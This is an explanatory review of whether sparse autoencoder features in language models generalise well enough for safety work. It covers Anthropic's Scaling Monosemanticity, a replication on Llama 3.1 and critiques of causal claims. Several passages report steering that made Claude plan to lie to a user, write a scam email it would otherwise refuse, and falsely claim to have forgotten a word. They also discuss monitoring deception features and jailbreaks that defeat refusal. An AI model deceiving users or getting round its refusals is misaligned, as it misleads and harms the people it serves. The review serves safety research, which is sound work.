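# Do interpretable features generalise well enough to serve AI safety?

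## What are features, and what was claimed for them?

Mechanistic interpretability research seeks to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal activity. In a large language model, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, that activity consists of long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers try to break these lists into units, called features, that match human concepts such as a landmark, a programming error or flattery. If the match is good, a developer could monitor a deception feature while a model works, or turn it down to make deception less likely.

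The AI company Anthropic gave the idea its best-known demonstration in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and used some of them to change what it wrote. They claimed that a tool called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields features people can interpret, and that those features can be used to steer a model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of the work on the open model Llama 3.1 and asked whether both claims generalise to features, texts and settings other than those in the demonstrations. The question has become more urgent because, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has spent the past year moving away from its long-term plan of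 decomposing whole models and towards research that can help safety work now or within about 18 months.

### What flows through a transformer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

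$$\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{x}_\ell + \mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{m}_\ell$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_\ell$ is the vector at one token position as it enters layer $\ell$. The layer's attention part produces $\mathbf{a}_\ell$, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) produces $\mathbf{m}_\ell$, working on one position at a time. The vector is a running total that researchers call the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading and writing its value. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through this vector, so changing it partway through the model changes the input to every later layer.

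Information moves only forward through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". At the word "bar", the model cannot tell which meaning is intended, because the words that settle it come later.

The obvious units to study are the neurons, the hidden units of each MLP. A neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If each neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could read the model neuron by neuron. Early attempts went badly. In the most famous case, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a small language model that Anthropic's team studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of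 14 on the team's interpretability rubric.

The leading explanation combined two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation vector extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of 4,000 dimensions can hold only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions cause little interference if each token involves only a few concepts. A neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, which would overlap with many of these directions, so the neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts.

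Researchers re-examined this diagnosis in 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, one of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations taken separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In a reply to Cammarata, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions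 almost intact. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total; the biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. If Cammarata is right, the original reason for building SAEs is weaker than it looked. That would not settle how good SAE features are, and labelling neurons and steering with them raises the same question about generalisation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

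An SAE is a shallow neural network that researchers train separately, on activations recorded from the language model. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries and computes $F$ feature activations, where $F$ is much larger than $D$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, F$$

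The function ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one vector per feature, each in proportion to that feature's activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_F + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

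Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offsets $b$ to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\, \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the SAE's activations and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty makes training favour solutions in which a few features account for each token, where the SAE could otherwise spread each vector thinly over all its features. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match.

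Templeton and colleagues used this version, but others differ in detail. The SAEs Jørgensen and Hansen used set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, and penalise the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

Neither loss includes a term for human concepts. Researchers hope that a sparse description will also be intelligible, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is only a proxy for interpretability. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of features that one SAE learns. A single "San Francisco" feature in Anthropic's smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

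The reconstruction is also incomplete. Anthropic's SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which may leave up to 35% of it outside the dictionary. Models predict text less well without the missing part. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of a leading SAE of the time would usually make a model predict the next token only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

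### How features get their labels

Training a dictionary produces features that have numbers but no names. People can inspect a few by hand, but a dictionary may hold millions, so language models write most of the labels. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model being studied and collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they share. To score the description, researchers have a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token of new passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score. In tests that need less compute, the language model predicts only whether a passage activates the feature at all.

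Automation has made labelling features affordable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also found that the machine-written explanations were similar to human ones.

A description with a good score may still fit a feature's weaker activations poorly, because it is based on the strongest ones. The procedure also examines only what activates the feature, so, as Ronge and colleagues point out, the label is independent of the feature's influence on behaviour. Anthropic's team gave the same warning about its own text examples, noting that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function. Steering tests for that influence by changing the feature and observing what the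 model then writes.

### Three ways to steer

Researchers steer with a feature by changing the residual stream along that feature's direction while the model runs. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the decoder vector of feature $i$ scaled to unit length, $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ the feature's activation in the matching units, and $M_i$ the feature's highest recorded activation on a reference corpus.

The method in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is clamping. It splits the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the SAE failed to capture, $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$. It then sets the chosen feature to a fixed value $c$ inside the reconstruction, leaves the other features alone and adds the error back unchanged. Since only one term of the sum has moved, the result simplifies to

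$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \bigl(c - a_i(\mathbf{x})\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Keeping the error term prevents the damage Bushnaq describes from being confused with the feature's effect. Anthropic applies the clamp at every token position and states $c$ as a multiple of the feature's maximum, so "5×" means $c = 5M_i$. Clamping to zero switches the feature off, and clamping to a negative value pushes the stream in the opposite direction, even though the encoder never produces a negative activation.

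Another recipe leaves the current activation alone and adds a multiple $k$ of the maximum:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + k\,M_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

On a token where the feature is inactive, this additive method has the same effect as clamping the feature to $kM_i$. The two methods differ when the feature is already active. If its activation is 0.8 of its maximum, clamping to 5× the maximum adds 4.2 times the maximum, while the additive method adds 5 times the maximum.

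The simplest recipe drops the maximum and adds a chosen length $s$ of the unit direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Papers report $c$, $k$ and $s$ alike as "steering strength", but their values are not comparable. Clamping a feature to zero removes it, while a coefficient of zero in the scheme of Ronge and colleagues leaves the model unchanged. A multiple of a feature's maximum activation depends on which texts were sampled, since adding texts can raise the maximum but not lower it. The effect of adding a vector of fixed length depends on the length of the residual stream vector, which varies with the model, the layer and any rescaling before training. Anthropic rescales its activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, so a typical vector in a model with 4,096 dimensions would have length 64. If a hypothetical feature in that model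 had a maximum of 12, steering at 5× would add a vector of length 60, nearly as long as the residual stream vector itself. The same addition to a residual stream vector of length 600 would be small, at a tenth of its length.

Jørgensen and Hansen try strengths from 100 to 575 on Google's Gemma 2, while Templeton and colleagues mostly stay between −10 and 10. The larger numbers do not imply a stronger push, because they are absolute activation values, whereas Templeton and colleagues use multiples of each feature's own maximum. On any one scale, only a limited range is useful. At about 100 times the maximum, Claude typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token.

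### Scaling Monosemanticity

Anthropic's researchers first made both claims in 2023 for a transformer with a single layer, arguing on their site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that its typical feature was interpretable. Many doubted that the method would work on a model of practical size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* addressed this doubt by applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, where it expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% of those in the largest were never active.

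To justify a feature's label, Templeton and colleagues wanted to show that the concept is present in the text whenever the feature is active, which they call specificity, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. They began with four features, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and weaker ones occurred on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

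To measure specificity, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the feature was irrelevant to the whole context. A 1 meant that it was only vaguely related, or related to something away from the highlighted words. A 2 meant that it was loosely related to those words or related to the context close by, and a 3 that it cleanly identified the text. Strong activations scored high for all four features, and scores fell as activation weakened. The researchers acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to interpret. For a fairer sample, they drew 100 features and 100 neurons at random and found the features significantly more interpretable on average, though many individual features could still have poor labels.

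Specificity measures only the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires. A safety monitor also needs sensitivity, the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure and left it to later work, apart from checking the bridge feature in several languages.

The steering results made the paper famous. When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10× its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. The effect was subtler with a feature for transit infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude normally answered "Walk". With the feature at 5× its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge", which is still a sensible sentence but with a different theme. The team had chosen each label from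 texts where the feature was active, then intervened in a conversation where it was not, and the effect still fitted the label. This gives the examples weight, although each involves only one prompt and one feature.

The team examined a "code error" feature more closely. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs. Clamping the feature to 3× on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Clamping it to −5× on faulty code made Claude give the output the program would have produced without the bug. With the same clamp and a small addition to the prompt, Claude rewrote the code correctly. The team calls this last effect delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

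Other features were more directly relevant to safety. Clamping a secrecy feature to 5× led Claude to plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. Clamping a scam-email feature to 10× led it to write a fraudulent request for money that it would otherwise have refused to write. In the example closest to a safety tool, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. A feature for internal conflict was active just before that reply, and when the researchers clamped it to 2×, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

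They also compared features with a simpler method that builds a steering direction from the difference between one or two positive and negative examples. In two of seven cases these directions worked about as well as features, and in the other five only features worked. They had chosen all seven cases because feature steering already worked there, so the comparison favours features. They expected that other methods might match or beat features given more examples.

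### The two claims and the authors' own caveats

The paper's key results include "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" and "Features can be used to steer large models". Neither sentence specifies how many features, or in what circumstances. The demonstrations support both claims if they mean only that some features are interpretable and some can be used for steering. Safety work relies on the claims being true of features in general, which would need much more evidence.

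Ronge and colleagues make the general reading precise with a working definition from Freiesleben: a feature is interpretable if it activates reliably when a concept appears in the input and if manipulating it changes that concept's role in the output. This definition ties the two claims together, because steering becomes both the intended safety tool and the main check that a machine-written label is right. Unreliable steering would therefore weaken both claims. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a philosophical analysis from 2026, uses a different standard for whether a unit is monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one thing. The unit must correspond to a single variable that has a causal role in the model, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation. An easily understood label is desirable but is weak evidence that a unit meets this standard.

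Anthropic's researchers thought it likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than a full set would contain. Claude could list every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, but rare elements did not. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features, while their largest had some 12 million. They also thought that finding every feature at every layer with current methods would probably take more computing power than training the model had. This is a problem for safety because some of the knowledge a developer would most like to monitor, such as the details of making a weapon, may well be rare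 in ordinary text.

An outside commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, makes the same point, that specificity does not show whether an SAE has found the important features. It also objects that the code error feature fires on many things that are not code errors. A monitor built on that feature would give too many false alarms, and raising the threshold to reduce them would let real errors through.

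Templeton and colleagues were just as careful about the safety-relevant features. They argued that a model trained on a wide range of text will represent lying and betrayal, and that representing lies is different from being able to lie or actually lying. They wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly so. Their results could mislead, they said, if the dictionary grouped fine-grained concepts in an accidental way or if a feature's effects on output diverged from what its activations suggest, though they had seen no evidence of either. They also noted that using interpretability to vouch for a model's safety would require the analysis to hold on inputs unlike those used to develop it. Their SAEs had not been trained on conversations between a user and an assistant, which is the setting in which people use Claude. They took the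 success of their steering experiments in that setting, and of the features on images, as an encouraging but very preliminary sign.

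## Why is a successful demonstration not enough?

Ronge and colleagues do not dispute that the Golden Gate Bridge feature behaved as Anthropic's team described. They dispute what follows from it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The demonstrations show that some features have accurate labels and steer a model in the way those labels suggest.
2. To understand and control a model, people need features that do this in general.
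3. The result must therefore hold for other features, in other contexts and at other steering settings.
4. The demonstrations do not show that it does, so someone has to test it.

A safety tool could fail on any of the dimensions in the third step. A developer cannot check a million labels by hand, so the labels must be right for features that nobody has inspected. A deployed model will process text that no researcher has tried, so the labels must hold there too. Anyone steering the model must also choose a workable strength and layer, often without knowing which choice will work. If each of these three requirements were met 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be met in only 73% of cases.

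The second step is the easiest to challenge. A developer who wants to suppress one behaviour may need only one good feature, and can test that feature directly even if the rest of the dictionary is poor. Features need to be reliable in general when the developer trusts their labels without testing each one, for instance when searching a whole dictionary for signs of an unforeseen problem. Ronge and colleagues have this wider ambition. They describe the goal as a causal understanding of the model, which would let people emphasise, play down or forbid text on topics of their choice.

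They also make an assumption about the standard of proof. If the approach is to be a candidate for safety-critical settings, they write, "even a few easily detectable shortcomings are cause for concern". This lets them argue from examples without measuring a failure rate, although how many failures are tolerable depends on the use. The word "easily" matters because a failure that turns up in a short search is unlikely to be very rare. If one feature in 10,000 misbehaved, someone who examined 50 features at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a bad one. This reasoning applies only to random searches, however, because someone who deliberately looks for failures can find rare ones quickly.

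### Repeating the demonstration on an open model

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so Ronge and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They worked with a public collection of SAEs called Llama Scope, which they accessed through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The collection has one dictionary of 32,768 features for the residual stream after each of the model's 32 layers, or 1,048,576 features in all. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels. For steering, the researchers had Llama continue a short prompt for 70 tokens, always with the same moderate level of randomness and the same random seed.

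They first looked for a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, with a clear meaning and a normal pattern of activation. They chose feature 9463 in layer 18, written 18/9463, which o4-mini had labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". On an English passage about a café, it responded to "coffee", "espresso" and words with similar meanings. It also responded to coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage. It did not respond to some specialist terms, including "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

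For the specificity test, Ronge and colleagues wrote or selected four sentences to fit each of Anthropic's four grades and measured how strongly they activated the feature. Anthropic had instead graded texts on which the feature was already active. The lowest grade included a sentence about quantum fluctuations, and the highest included one about a creamy cappuccino in a busy coffeehouse. Both the highest activation and the average of the non-zero activations rose from each grade to the next. However, the test used only sixteen sentences, and the grades are debatable because the sentences meant to be only loosely related to coffee mention a latte, an espresso, a macchiato and a frappé.

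Steering with the coffee feature also worked. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model named a margarita and then a mojito. With a steering coefficient of 2, the steered model named coffee and then discussed milk and sugar. A second prompt asked, in effect, for the name of a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil. The unmodified model answered "100% Arabica coffee". With a coefficient of −2, the steered model wrote "100% natural" and moved on to vitamins and protein. It no longer mentioned coffee, as intended, but it also no longer answered the prompt.

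These coefficients are on a different scale from Anthropic's. The paper's main text describes the coefficient as scaling the feature's current output, which would have no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, but the appendix describes it as multiplying the feature's vector, which would affect every token.

Steering also succeeded with features other than coffee. At a coefficient of 10, a feature labelled as expressing regret, mourning and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a story about going blind. At a coefficient of 15, a feature for lists made it describe photosynthesis using a lettered list of pigments. Another feature, for phrases such as "would have", filled a description of photosynthesis with conditional clauses. This last feature is more abstract than coffee, and both its activations and its steering effects matched its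 label.

The successes carry some weight because a different team obtained them on a different model, with dictionaries about a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest. The original results were evidently not peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's tools.

The fixed seed limits what each comparison can show. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the seed fixes the random numbers. With the same seed, the text would stay the same if steering left the probabilities alone, so the change from margarita to coffee shows that steering moved them, but not how far. A rise in the probability of "coffee" from 20% to 25% could change the choice on one seed but not on most others. Running the prompt with a hundred seeds would have shown how often steering changes the choice. The same caution applies to the steering failures that Ronge and colleagues went on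 to report.

Applying any of these results to Claude also requires assuming that different models develop similar features, which researchers call universality. Ronge and colleagues adopt a weak version, in which a model's features depend on its task, training data and architecture, so models that are similar in these respects develop similar features. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks clear principles for generalising from one model to another. Psychologists can at least try to draw a representative sample of people, but there is no agreed definition of a representative sample of language models.

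Trott's own experiment suggests that whether a finding carries over to another model depends on the kind of finding. It compared four small Pythia models, each trained nine times with different random seeds. All of them developed attention heads that attend to the previous token, and did so at a similar stage, after about 2 billion tokens of training. The location of those heads within the model varied much more. By analogy, finding a coffee feature in Llama makes it plausible that Claude has one too, but a wrong label on one Llama feature is little evidence about any particular feature of Claude. Problems that come from the method, such as labelling a feature from its strongest activations alone, are more likely to recur.

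### What one success or one failure proves

"Features work" can mean at least three things, and a single example bears on each of them differently.

| Claim | What one success proves | What one failure proves | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some features work | The claim is true | Nothing against it | One clear case |
| Most features work | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | A random sample of features |
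| This particular feature works reliably | It can work | It does not always work | Many trials of that feature, across contexts and settings |

The demonstrations establish the first claim beyond reasonable doubt but provide almost no evidence for the second. Suppose that only 5% of the 1,048,576 features in the Llama Scope dictionaries behaved well. Researchers would still have about 52,400 good ones to display. If they chose ten good features to show, readers would see ten good features whether the true share was 5% or 95%. Ten features drawn at random would distinguish the two cases, because all ten would be good about 60% of the time if the share were 95%, but only about once in ten trillion draws if it were 5%.

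Anthropic's comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons was evidence of this better kind, but it measured how interpretable the features were, not how well they steered the model.

Ronge and colleagues see selective presentation as the main fault in how the field reports its results. They argue that researchers tend to publish their most successful features without reporting what share of the dictionary these represent. They hold companies to a higher standard when outsiders cannot audit the model. They also point to a paper by Marks and colleagues that first advertised demonstrations on "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" and later dropped the phrase. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the change reflects growing awareness of the problem, although authors revise wording for many reasons.

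Anthropic's team has since been more open about its success rate with a related method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how features influence one another as Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a single prompt. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify. They called their case studies "existence proofs" and a biased sample. In one case study, features for a rhyming word were active before Claude began the line ending in that word, which suggests that it plans ahead. The team found such features in about half of the poems it examined.

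Lindsey and colleagues also defend this approach because they think qualitative investigations are the best way to judge such a method, just as a microscope is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. This is right for some scientific questions. For example, one well-tested case of planning is enough to refute the view that language models only ever improvise. But a developer who wants to rely on a planning feature as a monitor needs to know how consistently it appears, so the poems in which the team found no such feature matter as much as the others.

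The critics' evidence has to meet the same standard. Ronge and colleagues chose their failures by hand, including a feature labelled "references to coffee" that also fires on "coffin", and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources to be "exhaustive or even properly representative". Even if 95% of the features were good, a critic could choose examples from about 52,400 bad ones. Their examples cannot show that most features fail, and they have no count to support their claim that current methods "often" fall short of the reliability that safety needs. The examples do refute the claim that a developer can trust any plausible label without checking it, because one counterexample is enough for that.

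The steering successes are limited evidence even for the claim that features give control over a model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the kinds of evidence that can support a claim about features. For the claim that a feature gives control over a task, it rates a few selected examples of changed behaviour as weak evidence. Moderate evidence shows an improvement over a baseline and includes a check for effects on the model's other abilities. Stronger evidence also includes a comparison with other methods on equal terms and tests of whether the effect is robust and lasts. The survey grades labels on a similar scale. Support for a label is weak if it comes only from selected activating examples, and strong if the label holds when tested on near misses and distinguishes its feature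 from similar ones.

### When does a feature represent a concept?

Researchers can calculate a success rate from a sample of features only if they agree on what counts as success. Ronge and colleagues take their definition from *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a philosophical review of whether neural networks learn the concepts that people use. The definition starts from two things that concepts let people do. The first is to sort the world, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell that Munich and London both have one. The second is to perform tasks. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that she has never seen before.

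The definition's two conditions match these two roles. The first, coactivation, requires the part of the model to activate on instances of the concept. The second, functional role, requires that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the model's prediction.

In Freiesleben's example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve common sums it could solve before. The part can be a neuron, a variable or some combination, so it can be an SAE feature.

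The words "each time" make generality part of the definition, so even a striking demonstration on one prompt cannot meet it. The definition also allows for degrees, since a child may add positive numbers well but fail with negative ones, and Freiesleben notes that perfect representation is the exception. The practical question is therefore how closely a feature approaches the ideal and over what range of inputs.

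As worded, the definition's first condition requires sensitivity but not specificity, so an SAE feature that was active on every token would meet it for every concept. A useful test must also require specificity.

The second difficulty is that steering by amplifying a feature produces the most memorable demonstrations but is a weaker test of the second condition than suppressing one. Amplifying the coffee feature made Llama mention coffee where it would otherwise have mentioned cocktails, which shows that the feature's direction can introduce coffee into the text. But Freiesleben's addition example requires the model to lose an ability when the part is removed. The Swedish breakfast prompt comes closer to this, because the model was about to use the concept and suppressing the feature prevented it.

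In a 2023 review, Freiesleben complained that machine learning researchers were vague about what they meant by representing a concept, and so offered anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. He mainly criticised the idea that single units of a network stand for concepts. SAE features avoid part of that criticism because each one is a direction spread across many neurons, but the complaint about anecdotes still applies to them.

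### Correlation, intervention and counterfactuals

Even if a feature passed both of Freiesleben's tests on a large random sample of prompts, researchers could still draw the wrong conclusion from it, according to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper on causality and interpretability. They classify evidence using the causal ladder, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which covers patterns in observations. The next is intervention, the effect of changing something. The top rung is the counterfactual, what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

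Their worked example is refusal. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be a model's internal representation at some layer, and let $y$ indicate whether the model refuses a request.

A researcher who only observes the model can ask whether $\mathbf{h}$ predicts refusal, that is, whether

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{h}) \neq p(y).$$

Being able to predict from one layer whether a model will refuse a request does not show that the model represents refusal there or uses that layer to decide. The layer might carry other information, such as the topic of the request, that correlates with refusal.

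Next, the researcher can overwrite the representation with a chosen value $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and see whether the model refuses more or less often. In Pearl's notation, the comparison is between

$$p(y \mid do(\mathbf{h} := \tilde{\mathbf{h}})) \quad \text{and} \quad p(y).$$

A difference in refusal shows that intervening at this point in the model has an effect under the conditions tested. The researcher may still not have found *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may not hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

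Finally, take one prompt $\mathbf{x}_0$ on which a jailbreak succeeded. The counterfactual question is which change to the representation would have made the model refuse that prompt:

$$y_{\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \tilde{\mathbf{h}}}(\mathbf{x}_0) = \text{refusal}.$$

An answer would explain that one failure. Extending it to other prompts would need a causal model of how the relevant variables interact.

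Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. That is debatable for a neural network, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same seed and change a single activation. The network's equations are a complete causal model of the numbers it computes. However, claims about features use concepts such as refusal or honesty, and the equations do not provide a causal model in those terms.

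Both claims that Ronge and colleagues examine rest on the lower two rungs, association and intervention. A label that scores well predicts when a feature will activate on new text, which is an association. Even that association depends on the texts used for comparison. If honest statements in the sample also tend to be formal, a feature for formality would fit the label "honesty" equally well. Steering is an intervention, and Joshi and colleagues say that successful steering gives researchers a way to control behaviour. Success doesn't establish that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept, because the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

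Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that shows how this can happen. In a simplified version, an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is normally 0, though later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction between the two represents the concept, and tests this with one text that contains the concept and one that does not. The researcher replaces the diagonal component of the second text's activation with that of the first, which moves the second text's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the second coordinate alters the output as predicted, but through a route that the model was not using before the intervention.

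This makes steering a weaker check on labels. Sensible steering effects are some evidence that a label is roughly right, since a feature with a badly wrong label would seldom produce them. But steering a feature can reliably change the model's behaviour even if that feature isn't part of how the model normally works.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar warning from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguishing evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The difference arises because sudden silencing also disrupts regions downstream. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, to a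 degree that varies with the input. The effect of an intervention thus depends on the rest of the system as well as the part researchers changed, which is one reason to expect steering results to vary from one prompt to another.

The evidence may also fit several answers equally well, a problem Joshi and colleagues discuss as identifiability. Many different dictionaries can achieve nearly the same balance of reconstruction and sparsity, so a low training loss does not show that an SAE has found the model's own units. Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features changed between SAE training runs, while the subspaces they occupied (larger regions of activation space) stayed much the same. If that is typical, groups of features may generalise better than single ones, and a failed feature would not necessarily discredit its group.

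In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with what the paper's method could support. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supported. Typically, a paper found which features fire and then described what the model "represents", or reported a steering result and then said that a vector "controls" a concept.

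The figure is rough. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original ratings under human oversight, and the language models that repeated them agreed only moderately with one another. A cautious "may encode" counted the same under the scheme as a plain "encodes". When the researchers set aside phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47%. They stress that the study concerns wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

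Not everyone accepts that safety work needs this much causal theory. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should choose test tasks close to their real goal and judge a method by its results on them. Ronge and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that safety depends more on reliably controlling a model's output than on interpreting its internals in detail. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that stopped working when the data changed, and argue that developers could anticipate such failures before deployment if they knew which assumption a method depends on. They also acknowledge that extensive testing serves part of the same purpose,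 and that nobody has yet checked whether their framework can predict failures in advance.

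## Do feature labels hold across many features?

A label is a prediction about which texts will activate a feature. Ronge and colleagues tested the labels of several features in Llama. For each feature, they ran a short passage through the model, recorded where the feature fired, and then steered with it. Some labels passed and others failed badly. The features were hand-picked, so these results show how labels fail but not how often. Studies that sample features at random give a first idea of the failure rate.

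### Labels that fit and labels that mislead

Three labels fitted well. The feature for regret, mourning and sadness (17/16706) fired strongly on "regret", "grief", "sorrow" and "sadness", and more weakly on "heart" and "ache". The feature for "would have" and similar expressions (19/12491) fired most strongly on "have" after "would", and less on "could have" and "would be". The feature for lists (16/24361) fired on "checklist", "list" and a phrase about a note with labelled items, but also on a dash, which its label does not explain. These are the same three features that steered the model in line with their labels.

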